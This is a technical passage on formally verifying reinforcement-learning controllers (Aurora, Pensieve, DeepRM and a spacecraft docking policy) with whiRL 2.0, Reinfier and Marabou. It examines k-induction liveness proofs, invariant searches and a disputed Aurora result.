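ReLU(2x + 5y + 1) and ReLU(−4x + y − 2)

The output is three times the first value minus the second. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 2 and 3, the first weighted sum lies between 13 and 20, and the second between −8 and −3. The first ReLU therefore always passes its input through unchanged, and the second always outputs zero. The network reduces to the linear function 6x + 15y + 3, so the solver has no cases to split. If x can be as low as −1, the second sum ranges from −8 to 5, and the solver may have to consider both cases for the second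 ReLU.

In Aurora's unrolled queries, each copy of the network takes a sliding window of measurements, so consecutive copies share some of them. If a case split narrows a measurement's range in one copy, the range also narrows in every other copy whose window contains that measurement.

Input abstraction frees the fields that the user has marked as irrelevant, so an UNSAT answer also shows that the policy satisfies the property whatever those fields contain. For example, if a property of Aurora still held after the user freed the five oldest measurements, it would depend only on the five most recent ones. The Aurora case is an illustration from Amir and colleagues, who list abstraction among the features they used for Pensieve and DeepRM, but not for Aurora.

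All the experiments ran on a desktop computer with six Intel i5-8500 cores at 3 GHz and 32 GB of memory. The network sizes below come from Eliyahu and colleagues.

| Controller | Neurons | Published result | k | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 48 | Eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | 48 | Eventually lowers its rate under poor conditions | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
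| Pensieve | 384 | Does not prefer the highest resolution when downloads are slow | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | 20 | Prefers scheduling job 2 to waiting when all queued jobs are identical | not used | A few seconds |

### Aurora: two liveness proofs

The rate-increase property requires the network to eventually produce a positive output if conditions stay excellent. The query at k = 2 links two copies of the network, with 96 ReLUs between them. Marabou returned UNSAT, so the policy never goes two consecutive steps without raising its rate while conditions stay excellent.

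The rate-decrease property is the counterpart for poor conditions, where delay is low but every sending ratio is at least 2. The proof succeeded at k = 5, so the policy can hold or raise its rate at most four times in a row while these conditions last.

This second proof would settle a question that whiRL 1.0 left open when its loop search timed out at k = 9. A system can repeat a loop any number of times, so a single loop of non-good states produces runs of non-good states of every length. Ruling out five non-good states in a row therefore rules out such loops of every size. The proof query was also much harder than the loop search, which took whiRL 1.0 only minutes for each k from 4 to 6, even on a single thread of a slower processor.

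*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) later disputed the Aurora results. The rate-increase proof also conflicts with the earlier study by Eliyahu and colleagues, which reported a counterexample to that property at k = 2, in which the policy keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum. A loop like this makes the proof query SAT for every k, so the two results cannot both be right for the same network and encoding.

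Even if the proof is correct, it does not show that the sending rate recovers. Suppose the policy's outputs alternate between −5 and 1. Aurora's update rule then divides the rate by 1 + 5α and next multiplies it by 1 + α. The rate therefore falls over every pair of decisions, even though the policy never goes two decisions in a row without raising it.

A stronger property could exclude this behaviour. Over two decisions, one with a positive output and one with a negative output, the rate rises exactly when the sum of the outputs is positive. This condition is linear, so a solver could check it in the same unrolled query.

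### Why the Aurora properties were within reach

Every state in Aurora's model is initial, so the solver cannot start from an unreachable state. The smallest k that gives a proof is therefore one more than the length of the longest possible run of non-good states. If that run is short, k-induction succeeds without strengthening.

The properties also assume that the network conditions persist, so verifying them doesn't require knowing how the Internet responds to a change in sending rate. A very crude model of the environment is enough, because only responses that keep the conditions excellent have to be considered.

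The assumption also leaves the solver little to search. Two consecutive windows cover 11 decisions, and every sending ratio is fixed at 1, so the rate-increase query at k = 2 has 22 free measurements, each confined to an interval 0.01 or 0.02 wide. The rate-decrease query at k = 5 has 42 free measurements, including 14 sending ratios that can take large values. These wider ranges and the three additional copies of the network probably account for much of the difference in running time, from a few seconds for the rate-increase query to 4.5 hours for the rate-decrease query.

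The rate-increase property can hold only if the policy's output is positive for every window in the range that contains the same measurement ten times. Such a window can be followed by an identical one, so if the output is zero or negative, the system can stay there forever, which refutes the property. A user can check any one of these windows without a solver by evaluating the network once.

Amir and colleagues also note that the policy sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions. If their proof is correct, the output must change sign within these narrow ranges, so a difference of one or two hundredths in the measurements can determine whether Aurora speeds up or slows down.

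The narrow ranges limit what the proof covers. If even one of the ten latency ratios is 1.02, the state counts as good whatever the policy does. A real connection could have nearly perfect conditions for hours yet rarely satisfy the property's assumptions.

Network size also matters. Even five copies of the Aurora network contain only 240 ReLUs. Eliyahu and colleagues list larger learned systems from the same period, including the database optimiser NEO, which has about 1,500 neurons. Five copies of NEO would contain about 7,500.

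### Pensieve: a proof about one call

Pensieve chooses the resolution for the next chunk of a video. Its input consists of 25 numbers:

- the bitrate of the last chunk;
- the number of seconds of unwatched video in the buffer;
- the throughput for each of the last eight chunks;
- the download time for each of the last eight chunks;
- the size of the next chunk at each of six resolutions;
- the number of chunks left.

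Eliyahu and colleagues had tested two properties of Pensieve. On a fast connection, it should not stream a whole video at the lowest resolution. whiRL 1.0 found violations of this for short videos of 12 to 36 seconds. On a slow connection, Pensieve should not keep choosing resolutions above the lowest. whiRL 1.0 found no violation up to k = 8, where the query took about an hour, but could not prove the property for longer videos. The researchers suspected Pensieve did better on slow connections because its reward function heavily penalises pauses in playback.

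Amir and colleagues proved a version of the slow-connection property at k = 1. The liveness query that they print links k states with k − 1 transitions, so at k = 1 it contains no transition at all:

∃ x₁ : ¬G(x₁)

The query is satisfiable if some input in the assumed range leads to an undesirable output. An UNSAT result therefore means that the property holds at every step whose inputs stay in that range. This is ordinary verification of one network call, and the proof uses no information about how one choice affects the next. whiRL 1.0 could have run the same query by treating every state as initial and setting k to 1.

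The proof applies only when each chunk contains four seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The researchers call these assumptions realistic, but the proof doesn't cover a connection that needs 20 seconds per chunk, where a high resolution would do even more harm.

The solver also checked a weaker property than the one in the paper's main text, which is that Pensieve should lower the resolution before the download finishes if chunks arrive slowly and the buffer is small. The encoding in the online appendix requires only that the network not prefer the highest resolution. A policy that always chose the second-highest of the six resolutions would pass this check without lowering the resolution, and the video could still pause repeatedly. The encoded property does imply that a stream at the highest resolution steps down at the next decision.

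The encoded property is stricter than the original in one respect. Eliyahu and colleagues allowed some poor choices as long as a better one eventually followed, whereas the k = 1 result rules out preferring the highest resolution in any call.

The query took about 20 minutes, even though whiRL 1.0 had solved a two-step query for the slow-connection property in seconds. The older query started from Pensieve's narrow set of initial states, where most of the history is zero, while the new one had to cover every history in the assumed range. With 384 neurons and many more free inputs, a single call can be harder to verify than several calls from a narrow starting point.

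### DeepRM: one result for every level of utilisation

DeepRM manages ten units of processing power and ten units of memory. At each step, it either schedules one of the five jobs in its queue or waits. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one time step, and a large job needs all ten units of each for 20 time steps. Amir and colleagues returned to three properties from the earlier study:

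- If all resources are free and the queue is full of small jobs, waiting should not be the preferred action.
- If no resources are free and the queue is full of small jobs, waiting should be the preferred action.
- If no resources are free and the queue is full of large jobs, waiting should be the preferred action.

whiRL 1.0 had verified the property for free resources and found counterexamples to the other two. These counterexamples could have been rare exceptions, so the researchers used abstraction to find out how general the failure was. They let the inputs that describe resource use take any value, and compared only two of the network's outputs. Within seconds, the tool proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, the network gives a higher probability to scheduling job 2 than to waiting, however busy the cluster is.

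The network therefore never prefers waiting when the queue is full of identical jobs. This confirms the property for free resources, but for the wrong reason, since the network would still prefer another action to waiting if the cluster were full. It also means that the other two properties fail in every state they cover, not only in the counterexamples that whiRL 1.0 found.

Amir and colleagues conclude that the network is biased towards job 2. The proof shows only that the network ranks job 2 above waiting, and it could rank another job higher still. The proof also establishes only the order of the probabilities, not their values. If DeepRM picks its actions at random according to those probabilities, as the original version does, it can still wait in up to half of these cases. Eliyahu and colleagues had trained a deterministic variant for their tests. They also point out that some learned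 systems include hand-written rules that override bad decisions.

k-induction played no part in this result, because the property concerns one call and the query needs no transitions. The network's size helps to explain the speed. Each state is an image with at least 2,400 entries, but the network has only 20 neurons. Even a solver that tried every pattern of zero and non-zero outputs would face at most about a million cases.

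### Two binary searches on Aurora

When a property is false, a user may still want to know how badly the policy can violate it, so whiRL 2.0 relaxes the property until it holds. In their conference talk, Amir and colleagues describe this as a search for the "2nd best" behaviour. They call the resulting bounds invariants.

Their first algorithm, for what they call invariant A, concerns excellent conditions. Ideally Aurora would never lower its rate in this situation, but sometimes it does. The algorithm looks for a limit on the size of the decrease. The user chooses a slack ε and a precision η, and every query uses the same inputs:

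- latency gradients between −ε and ε;
- latency ratios between 1 and 1 + ε;
- sending ratios equal to 1.

The tool then checks whether the output can be at most u, for different values of u. It starts with a large negative number, which it assumes is impossible, and 0, which it assumes is possible. At each step it tests the midpoint, which replaces the possible value if the answer is SAT and the impossible value if it is UNSAT. The search stops when the two values are less than η apart.

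Suppose the lowest output the network can produce under excellent conditions is −1.3. With a starting value of −8 and a precision of 0.3, the tool tests −4, −2, −1, −1.5 and −1.25, and returns −1.5. This means the network never outputs −1.5 or lower in these conditions. By Aurora's update rule, a single decision therefore divides the sending rate by less than 1 + 1.5α.

Binary search works here because the answer changes only once as the range tightens. If an output of at most −2 is impossible, so is an output of at most −4. Amir and colleagues observe that for many properties of networking controllers, tightening a range can turn SAT into UNSAT but never the reverse.

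The algorithm for invariant B concerns poor conditions. Delay stays within the same narrow ranges, and every sending ratio lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit P. The user chooses P, and the tool searches for a value of L above which the policy always slows down. Starting with L = 1, it uses Marabou to check whether the output can be zero or positive. It raises L if the result is SAT, lowers L if the result is UNSAT, and stops when the two limits are at most 1 apart.

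With P = 100 and a true threshold of 50.11, the first midpoint is 50.5, where the query is UNSAT. The queries at the next six midpoints, 25.75, 38.13, 44.31, 47.41, 48.95 and 49.73, are all SAT, which raises the lower bound on the threshold to 49.73. The tool returns 50.5, and the UNSAT result there alone proves that the policy always slows down if all ten sending ratios lie between 50.5 and 100.

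The printed algorithm has a small gap because it never tests its starting assumption that L = P gives UNSAT. If every midpoint gives SAT, the tool returns P as a proved limit, even though the solver has not checked it. The starting value for invariant A has the same problem if the user picks a number that isn't low enough. One more query on the returned value would close the gap in either case.

Both searches finished within a few seconds. The conference paper does not report the numerical bounds, so a reader cannot tell how large a decrease Aurora might make under excellent conditions.

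### Policies with equal rewards and different behaviour

Amir and colleagues also used the search for invariant B to compare policies. They trained several Aurora networks on the same data until each reached an average reward similar to that of the original controller. The search revealed two different patterns in how the networks responded to heavy losses.

For some networks, only the proportion between the sending ratios mattered. The policy could fail to slow down if the highest ratio in its window was at least twice the lowest, but it behaved as desired if the ratios were closer together. Other networks were sensitive to the absolute values. Such a network might always slow down if all ratios were between 1 and some number M, but sometimes fail to if they could go slightly above M.

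Yang and colleagues report a result that fits the first pattern. In a similar search on an Aurora network with an upper limit of 100, they found a threshold of 50.11, almost exactly half the limit.

The way ReLU networks scale may explain this pattern. If a ReLU network's neurons add no constants, doubling every input doubles the output and leaves its sign unchanged. Real networks add constants, and here the latency inputs also stay close to 0 or 1, but both matter little when the sending ratios are large. Whether the policy speeds up or slows down then depends mainly on the proportions between the ratios.

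The range in the second pattern, from 1 to M, includes the case where every sending ratio is exactly 1, meaning that no traffic is lost. If delay is also low, as it is in the search for invariant B, the connection is excellent. A policy that always slows down in this range would then lower its rate forever, which violates the rate-increase property. A liveness proof for one Aurora network therefore may not hold for another with the same reward.

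The researchers don't say how many networks they trained or how many followed each pattern. The comparison shows that policies that earn equal rewards can generalise differently, but not how often they do.

More training may not remove such problems. Eliyahu and colleagues checked their own Aurora network during seven training episodes. The properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the others failed throughout. The researchers suggest that the reward function penalizes some mistakes so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid them, but gives too little incentive to correct others.

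### Are these bounds inductive invariants?

Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of the state space into two parts, with no transition from the first to the second. This is the same idea as an inductive invariant, but the bounds from the two searches do not provide such a division.

If the solver has proved the condition "if conditions are excellent, the output is greater than −1.5" for every state, then every state in S satisfies it. The condition is trivially inductive, because no transition can leave S. But it excludes no states, so adding it to another property can't make a failed inductive step succeed. At most, it might help the solver finish sooner.

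The input range from invariant B excludes states, but it is not inductive. If all ten sending ratios lie between 50.5 and 100, the following window can still contain a sending ratio of 1, because the model does not restrict the next measurement to that range. The same should happen on a real network, because the policy slows down in this range and losses should then fall.

The bounds concern single calls, since each query contains one copy of the network and no transition relation. Yang and colleagues also describe these invariants as what remains when the verification depth is limited to k = 1.

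None of the published proofs uses such a bound to repair a failed inductive step. Amir and colleagues present invariant search as a way to help prove other properties, but both Aurora liveness proofs use the original properties alone. The researchers also list invariant search among the features they used for DeepRM, but describe only abstraction there.

A bound on a single call can still be a strong guarantee. If it holds in every state, it holds at every time step, so no induction is needed. The liveness proof for poor conditions allows Aurora up to four wrong decisions before it slows down, but within the range found for invariant B, Aurora must slow down at the first decision.

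## Checking the Aurora results with a second tool

A solver checks only the constraints it is given, so whiRL 2.0's two Aurora proofs are valid only if the researchers wrote the right ones. Yang and colleagues encoded the Aurora properties again in their own tool, Reinfier. According to the February 2025 revision of their paper, Reinfier falsified the property that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under poor conditions, which whiRL 2.0 had proved at k = 5. The whiRL researchers reportedly confirmed a mistake.

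### How Reinfier encodes a property

Reinfier leaves the solving to existing verifiers, including Marabou, which whiRL also uses. The new part is DRLP, a small language for writing the queries. A DRLP script resembles Python and has three parts:

- variables, which can hold lists of values, so that one script produces many queries;
- conditions on the inputs and transitions, after the marker @Pre;
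- the result that the user expects, after the marker @Exp.

DRLP replaces hand-written calls to a solver's programming interface, since Yang and colleagues consider such calls hard to read and reuse. A DRLP script contains the property to be checked, whereas a whiRL query has to contain its negation. For example, to check that "the output is eventually negative", a whiRL user has to encode "every output is zero or positive".

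Mistakes are still possible because DRLP joins conditions with "and" in a block marked `range`, and with "or" in a block marked `orange`. The properties "Aurora lowers its rate at every step" and "Aurora lowers its rate at some step" therefore differ by one letter, and a solver would accept either.

For k-induction, Reinfier uses the safety step described earlier and applies the script's input bounds and extra conditions to all k + 1 states. This query does not fit liveness properties, which need the expected result to hold only once, and Yang and colleagues give no separate induction query for them.

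### Four properties, three tools

Reinfier's four Aurora properties use the same narrow latency ranges as the whiRL studies. The bounds differ only under poor conditions, where Reinfier limits every sending ratio to between 2 and 100 and the whiRL studies set no upper limit.

| Property | Conditions | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 | Reinfier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually changes its rate | Excellent | No violating loop up to k = 10 | No separate proof in the paper | Proved |
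| Eventually raises its rate | Excellent | Violated at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 | Falsified |
| Lowers its rate at the next step | Poor | Violated at k = 1 | Violated at k = 1 | Falsified |
| Eventually lowers its rate | Poor | No violating loop up to k = 8, then timeouts | Proved at k = 5 | Falsified |

Yang and colleagues compare their results with a single "whiRL" column that merges the results of the two earlier papers. It lists eventual change and eventual decrease as proved and the other two properties as falsified. Yang and colleagues mention only one disagreement, over eventual decrease. But whiRL 2.0's published proof of eventual increase also contradicts both whiRL 1.0 and Reinfier, which the merged column doesn't show. So neither of the two Aurora liveness proofs has been confirmed by a second tool.

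### The dispute over eventual decrease

The two formulations differ slightly, but this can't explain the disagreement. Reinfier's upper limit of 100 and its "no state cycle" condition, which excludes runs that repeat a state, only remove runs from the search. Any run of k states that violates Reinfier's version therefore also violates whiRL's version for the same network. If whiRL 2.0 had correctly ruled out a run of five non-good states, Reinfier could not have found one.

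The whiRL 2.0 result allows up to four wrong decisions in a row, so Reinfier contradicts it only with a run of at least five states. Reinfier could have found a run of only four. Yang and colleagues do not state which k or which trained network they used for this property.

Another of their results suggests that k may have been small. They searched for the lowest sending ratio above which Aurora lowers its rate at every step, and the lowest above which it does so at at least one step. Both searches returned 50.11. The second requirement is weaker, so its threshold would probably be lower if the search covered several steps. At k = 1 the two requirements are identical, which would explain the match. If the main check also stopped at k = 1, its "falsified" result would only repeat the known finding that Aurora does not always slow down immediately.

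A longer run without repeated states would not refute the liveness property either, since the policy might slow down at the next step. Refuting the property requires a loop, or some other argument that the run can continue forever.

The reported confirmation is therefore better evidence than the result in the table. Yang and colleagues write that the whiRL authors confirmed "a mistake in their papers" after receiving feedback. They attribute the error to an incorrect encoding of the property but do not identify the faulty constraint. The repository *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* contains only version 1, dated 18 May 2021, and its page has no correction or warning that one of the results is in doubt.

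With the mistake confirmed, the proof at k = 5 no longer counts as evidence for eventual decrease, though the property could still be true. whiRL 1.0 found no loop up to k = 8, which offers some support, but whiRL 2.0's bounded search comes from whiRL 1.0, so the error may affect both.

### A test with one repeated measurement

A much smaller query could refute eventual decrease for every k at once. Take a window that contains the same triple of measurements ten times, with latency gradient g, latency ratio ℓ and sending ratio r. As with eventual increase, such a window can follow itself forever if the model allows the newest measurement to take any value in its range. The question is whether the policy ever makes the wrong decision in such a state:

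∃ g, ℓ, r : −0.01 ≤ g ≤ 0.01 ∧ 1 ≤ ℓ ≤ 1.01 ∧ 2 ≤ r ≤ 100 ∧ N(g, ℓ, r, …, g, ℓ, r) ≥ 0

If the answer is SAT, the policy can hold or raise its rate forever under constant heavy losses. The property is then false in the model, and the liveness query is SAT for every k, so any reported proof must contain an error.

The query needs one copy of the network and has three free inputs, whereas the proof query at k = 5 needs five copies and has 42. It is also small enough to solve exhaustively. In Aurora's default design, the 48 hidden neurons form two layers, of 32 and 16, and only the first layer receives the measurements directly. For each neuron in the first layer, the weights of the ten repeated gradients add up to a single weight, and the same is true of the two ratios. Each of these 32 neurons therefore switches between zero and a positive output along a plane in three-dimensional space. The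 planes divide the space into at most

1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 = 5,489

regions. Within one region, the first layer is linear, so each of the 16 neurons in the second layer also switches along a plane. Those planes cut the region into at most 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 parts, which makes about 3.8 million parts in total. The network is linear in each part, so a program could solve one small linear problem per part, far fewer than the general limit of 2⁴⁸.

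A policy that reacts only to changes in the loss rate would fail this test. For example, if its output is the previous sending ratio minus the newest one, a constant loss rate always gives an output of zero, and the policy never slows down however many packets it loses.

An UNSAT answer would not prove the property. For example, suppose a policy takes two sending ratios as input and outputs their absolute difference minus 1. Under constant losses the ratios are equal and the output is −1, so the policy passes the test. But if the ratios alternate between 2 and 4, the output is 1 at every step and the policy speeds up forever. Finding this loop requires a test with two alternating triples, which has six free inputs and two copies of the network.

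The test also assumes that the network's output does not constrain the newest measurement. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry, but the 30 inputs contain sending ratios, not rates. If their code links the newest ratio to the output, the test must include the same link, and some constant windows may no longer be able to follow themselves.

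### Was eventual increase proved or refuted?

For eventual increase, the two whiRL studies use the same ranges and the same definition of a good state, so the formulation does not explain why one study found a violating loop and the other found a proof. The loop is physically plausible, since a sender that keeps slowing down on an uncongested link will still see excellent conditions.

One possible explanation is that the later paper misnamed the property it proved. In their conference talk, Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, with k = 2 next to eventual increase and k = 1 next to "next-step decrease", which they describe as violated. whiRL 1.0 found its counterexamples at these depths, so the k = 2 may mark the older violation. The property that whiRL 2.0 proved would then be eventual change. This reading fits Yang and colleagues' merged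 column, which lists eventual change as proved by whiRL and eventual increase as falsified.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. The two teams may instead have used different trained networks, in which case both results could be correct, or one of the encodings may be wrong. The papers do not show which explanation is right.

Evaluating the network once could narrow this down. In the loop formula that Eliyahu and colleagues give, k = 2 means the second state equals the first, so the counterexample is a constant window, and the policy lowers its rate there. For eventual change, the same search found no constant window on which the output is exactly zero. A ReLU network's output is continuous, and any constant window in the range can be changed gradually into any other while staying constant. If the output were negative on one and positive on another, it would be zero somewhere in between.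 The two results therefore imply that this policy lowers its rate on *every* constant window under excellent conditions.

Anyone with the whiRL 2.0 network could test it on a window where every gradient is 0 and both ratios are always 1. A negative or zero output would refute eventual increase for that network. A positive output would suggest that the two studies used different networks, though it would not prove that the property holds.

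The argument assumes the printed formula's definition of k = 2. Eliyahu and colleagues also describe loops of length 2 that alternate between two triples in their discussion of the experiments. If their counterexample has this form, it still rules out a proof for any k, but it doesn't determine the sign of the output on constant windows.

### The threshold near 50

Reinfier also verified that Aurora's policy lowers its rate at every step if all ten sending ratios lie between 50.11 and 100 and the latency measurements stay in the usual narrow ranges. Any constant window that violates eventual decrease within Reinfier's limits must therefore have a sending ratio below 50.11.

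At a sending ratio of 50.11, about 2 percent of packets arrive, and at a ratio of 100, 1 percent do. The guarantee therefore covers only connections that lose at least 98 percent of their traffic. If the lower limit is below the threshold, the policy fails to slow down in at least one window, but not necessarily whenever losses are lighter. The upper limit of 100 is a choice, and if the network's output depends mainly on the proportions between the ratios, a limit of 10 might give a threshold near 5.

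Yang and colleagues present the search as an "intuitiveness examination". They raise the lower limit from 1 to 100 and count how often the result switches between falsified and proved. Aurora passes because the result switches only once, but every policy would pass, because raising the lower limit only removes windows from the range. The informative result is the threshold at which the switch happens.

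A related search limits how much the policy can raise the sending rate under heavy losses. For sending ratios between 2 and 100, where at least half the packets are being lost, Reinfier found that the output stays below 86. By Aurora's update rule, a single decision therefore multiplies the rate by less than 1 + 86α. Because the verification result switches at 86, the network's output probably comes close to that value on some windows, which would be a large rate increase despite the losses.

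### What a correct solver does not check

A sound solver returns UNSAT only if no values satisfy the constraints it received. If the user shifts the window in the wrong direction, reverses an inequality or links the wrong copies of the network, the solver may correctly rule out runs of the wrong system. Unintended extra constraints are especially dangerous in a proof because they can exclude possible violations.

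Some of these errors are easy to catch before a long computation:

- **Remove the conditions on the output.** For Aurora, the remaining query should be SAT, because a constant window can follow itself. UNSAT means that the constraints contradict each other.
- **Replace the policy with one that always outputs 1.** This policy never slows down, so the query for eventual decrease should be SAT for every k.
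- **Insert a run from a simulator.** Its states should satisfy the transition constraints. If they don't, the model excludes behaviour that can occur.

The faulty whiRL encoding probably did not contain a plain contradiction, because a solver usually finds one quickly and this query took about 4.5 hours. The constant policy might have exposed a subtler error.

Yang and colleagues' paper contains such a mistake. In one of their searches, the latency ratio ranges from a variable lower limit up to 1.01, and the reported threshold for the lower limit is 98.07. No number is both at least 98.07 and at most 1.01, so the property as printed would hold trivially. The upper limit was presumably meant to be much higher, and the error may be only in the table.

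A second encoding by other people helps because they would have to make the same mistake to get the same wrong answer. Reinfier is only partly independent of whiRL. Its developers wrote their own encoding, but they based its algorithms on the whiRL papers, and both tools can use Marabou. If both teams used Marabou for Aurora, a disagreement would suggest a difference in the encodings or the networks. Agreement would be less reassuring, because a bug in Marabou could make both results wrong.

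Newer versions of Marabou can produce proofs of UNSAT answers that a separate, much simpler program can check. This protects against solver bugs but doesn't catch errors in the query itself. If the 2021 query for eventual decrease encoded the wrong property, a checker could still have accepted its proof. Ruling out such errors would also require a proof that the query follows from a readable statement of the property and the environment.

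A SAT answer is easier to check because a reader can verify the counterexample directly. For five steps of Aurora, it consists of 42 numbers. Without relying on either tool, a reader can run the network five times and confirm that every output is zero or positive and that each window is the previous one shifted by one place. If Yang and colleagues published such a run together with the network, readers could check whether whiRL 2.0's proof fails for that network. A single constant window with a non-negative output would also refute eventual decrease itself.

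## Changing the controller to suit the proof: the spacecraft docking study

In the Aurora studies, researchers took a trained policy as given and looked for properties they could prove about it. Developers who control the training can also train a new policy that is easier to verify. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The retrained controller passed every query, but the property they proved does not guarantee that the spacecraft ever docks.

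### The docking task

The task comes from a 2022 set of aerospace benchmarks. A spacecraft called the deputy has to reach a second one, the chief, which stays at the origin of the coordinate system. Motion is limited to a plane, so the state has four variables: the position (x, y) and the velocity (ẋ, ẏ). The policy outputs two thrust forces, Fx and Fy, each between −1 and 1 newton. The deputy then moves according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation for two craft in nearby orbits:

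ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fx/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + Fy/m

Here m = 12 kg is the deputy's mass and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, about one orbit every 102 minutes. The policy acts once per second. In one second, full thrust changes the speed along one axis by about 0.083 m/s, while the orbital terms contribute less than 0.0005 m/s in the region studied. The deputy therefore moves almost as it would in empty space.

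With a fixed time step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust, which suits a solver like Marabou. (The printed formula for the new ẋ has Fx in one place where the equations above give Fy. Taken literally, one newton would change the speed by about 162 m/s in a second, so this is presumably a misprint that the code does not share.)

The original goal region is a circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. Mandal and colleagues replace it with a square inside the circle, |x| ≤ 0.35 and |y| ≤ 0.35, because a solver can handle straight edges more easily. The benchmark also has a speed limit that tightens as the deputy approaches:

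√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

This allows about 0.25 m/s at a distance of 25 m and 0.2 m/s at the chief.

### Why distance alone does not work

The liveness query from the Aurora studies would be far too large here. A deputy that starts 25 m away on one axis and approaches at 0.2 m/s needs 124 steps to reach the square, so ruling out long runs of undocked states would take more than 120 linked copies of the network.

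The usual alternative is a ranking function, which assigns each state a number that cannot fall below zero and drops by at least a fixed amount every few steps until the system reaches its goal. Since the number can't drop forever, the system must get there. The solver then only has to check a few steps at a time, from every possible starting state.

Distance to the chief, the obvious candidate, can rise even when the policy does everything right. Suppose the deputy is at x = 10 m and drifting away at 0.2 m/s. Even with full thrust towards the chief, it drifts out to about 10.23 m and does not get closer than its starting point until the fifth step. A learned policy may brake less sharply or take a wider turn.

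The speed, however, falls at the very first step, from 0.2 to about 0.12 m/s. Mandal and colleagues therefore accept a decrease in either quantity. Let D = |x| + |y| be the Manhattan distance and V = |ẋ| + |ẏ| the summed speed. The property is that, after k steps,

Dₖ < D₀ − ε or Vₖ < V₀ − ε

for some fixed ε > 0. Both measures are sums of absolute values, which Marabou can encode, whereas ordinary distance and speed contain square roots.

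Mandal and colleagues call this k-induction, but k has a different role here than in the safety rule. It is the number of steps until the decrease, and the query includes no assumptions about the states in between. As a result, a larger k can make a proof fail, since a deputy that is closer after five steps may be farther away after six. Requiring a decrease at *some* step up to k would avoid this without extra copies of the network.

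### The first attempt and the retrained controller

Mandal and colleagues first tried the benchmark's own controller, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification took a long time, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k they tested. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest at about (0.53, 0.51), less than 0.2 m outside the goal square on each axis. It moves steadily away and turns back only after many steps.

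This is a different kind of failure from the spurious ones described earlier. The transitions are exact and the deputy could plausibly start there, so the controller really does behave this way. It may still dock in the end, but a proof based on short-term progress can't succeed. The researchers made four changes and trained a new controller:

- **Size.** They cut each hidden layer from 256 to 20 neurons and replaced the hyperbolic tangent with ReLUs, so one copy of the network has 40 ReLUs.
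- **Inputs.** The original network also received its current speed and the current speed limit, both non-linear functions of the state. The new one receives only the four state variables.
- **Starting distance.** Training flights began 5 m from the chief instead of 150 m, and had to come within 0.25 m instead of 0.5 m.
- **Reward.** The reward for approaching the chief now depends on the Manhattan distance, the same measure as in the property.

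The new distance reward is the increase, from one step to the next, in

2 · 2^(−D/5) + 2 · 2^(−D/0.5)

The first term doubles with every 5 m of progress and the second with every 0.5 m. The reward for moving from 5 m to 4 m is about 0.15, while the reward for the last metre is about 1.76. The second term therefore strongly rewards finishing the approach, where the old controller had wandered off. From the counterexample's starting point, the new controller flies almost straight to the goal.

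Mandal and colleagues report only the combined effect of the four changes, so it is unclear which made the proof possible. They also don't compare the two controllers' fuel use or docking times. The proof does not apply to the original controller, which is a different network.

### Results: 71 regions without a counterexample

The queries covered positions up to 25 m from the chief on each axis, well beyond the 5 m from which training flights began, and velocities between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s on each axis. The researchers split the positions into 25 squares and tried k = 1 to 20 on each, with a limit of about 1.4 hours per query. When a square timed out, they divided it further, ending up with 71 subregions.

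Marabou returned UNSAT for all 71:

| | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Time in seconds | 0.02 | 1.76 | 194 | 4,296 |

The times add up to a little under four hours, and the slowest subregion took 72 minutes. At k = 12 the query contains 480 ReLUs, twice as many as whiRL 2.0's largest Aurora query. The hardest subregions were near the goal, while some distant ones needed no further splitting. Far from the chief, the right action is much the same everywhere, but close to it, a small change in position can reverse the direction the deputy should thrust.

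Simulated flights from random starting points also satisfied the property.

The verified region must have left out the state in which the deputy is at rest exactly at the origin. D and V are both zero there and neither can fall, so the property is false for every k. Mandal and colleagues state their bounds without an exception, but a correct solver could not have returned UNSAT for a region that contains this state. They presumably excluded the goal square, which would be reasonable, since a docked spacecraft doesn't need to make further progress.

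### What the property implies

Mandal and colleagues prove that if the property holds in every state, the deputy must at some point move towards the chief. Suppose it never does, so that D never falls from one step to the next. The first alternative then always fails, so the second must hold at every step, and V drops by more than ε each time. After more than V₀/ε steps, V would be negative, which is impossible.

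The argument also limits how long the deputy can take to move closer. V₀ is at most 0.4 in the verified region and k is at most 12, so if ε were 0.01, the limit would be about 480 steps. The researchers do not give the value of ε they used.

But moving closer once is very different from docking. The property allows D to fall while V rises, and then V to fall while D rises, so the deputy can end up where it started. Suppose a policy steers the deputy around the chief in an ellipse, once every 32 steps (ignoring the small orbital terms):

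| Step | Position | Velocity | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.12) | 1 | 0.12 |
| 8 | (0, 0.6) | (−0.20, 0) | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 16 | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.12) | 1 | 0.12 |
| 24 | (0, −0.6) | (0.20, 0) | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 32 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.12) | 1 | 0.12 |

Either D or V falls from each row to the next. The property also holds at the steps in between if k can be 4 for some states and 8 for the others. The decrease is always at least 0.02. The loop requires less than half the available thrust, stays within the speed limit and never touches the goal square. The deputy could therefore circle the chief forever without violating the property.

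Nothing suggests that the retrained controller does this, and its simulated flights look direct, but a liveness proof is meant to rule such behaviour out.

### The missing second property

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish docking. They say a second property is needed, and leave its verification to future work. It requires that once the deputy starts moving towards the chief, it gets closer by more than ε within some number of steps:

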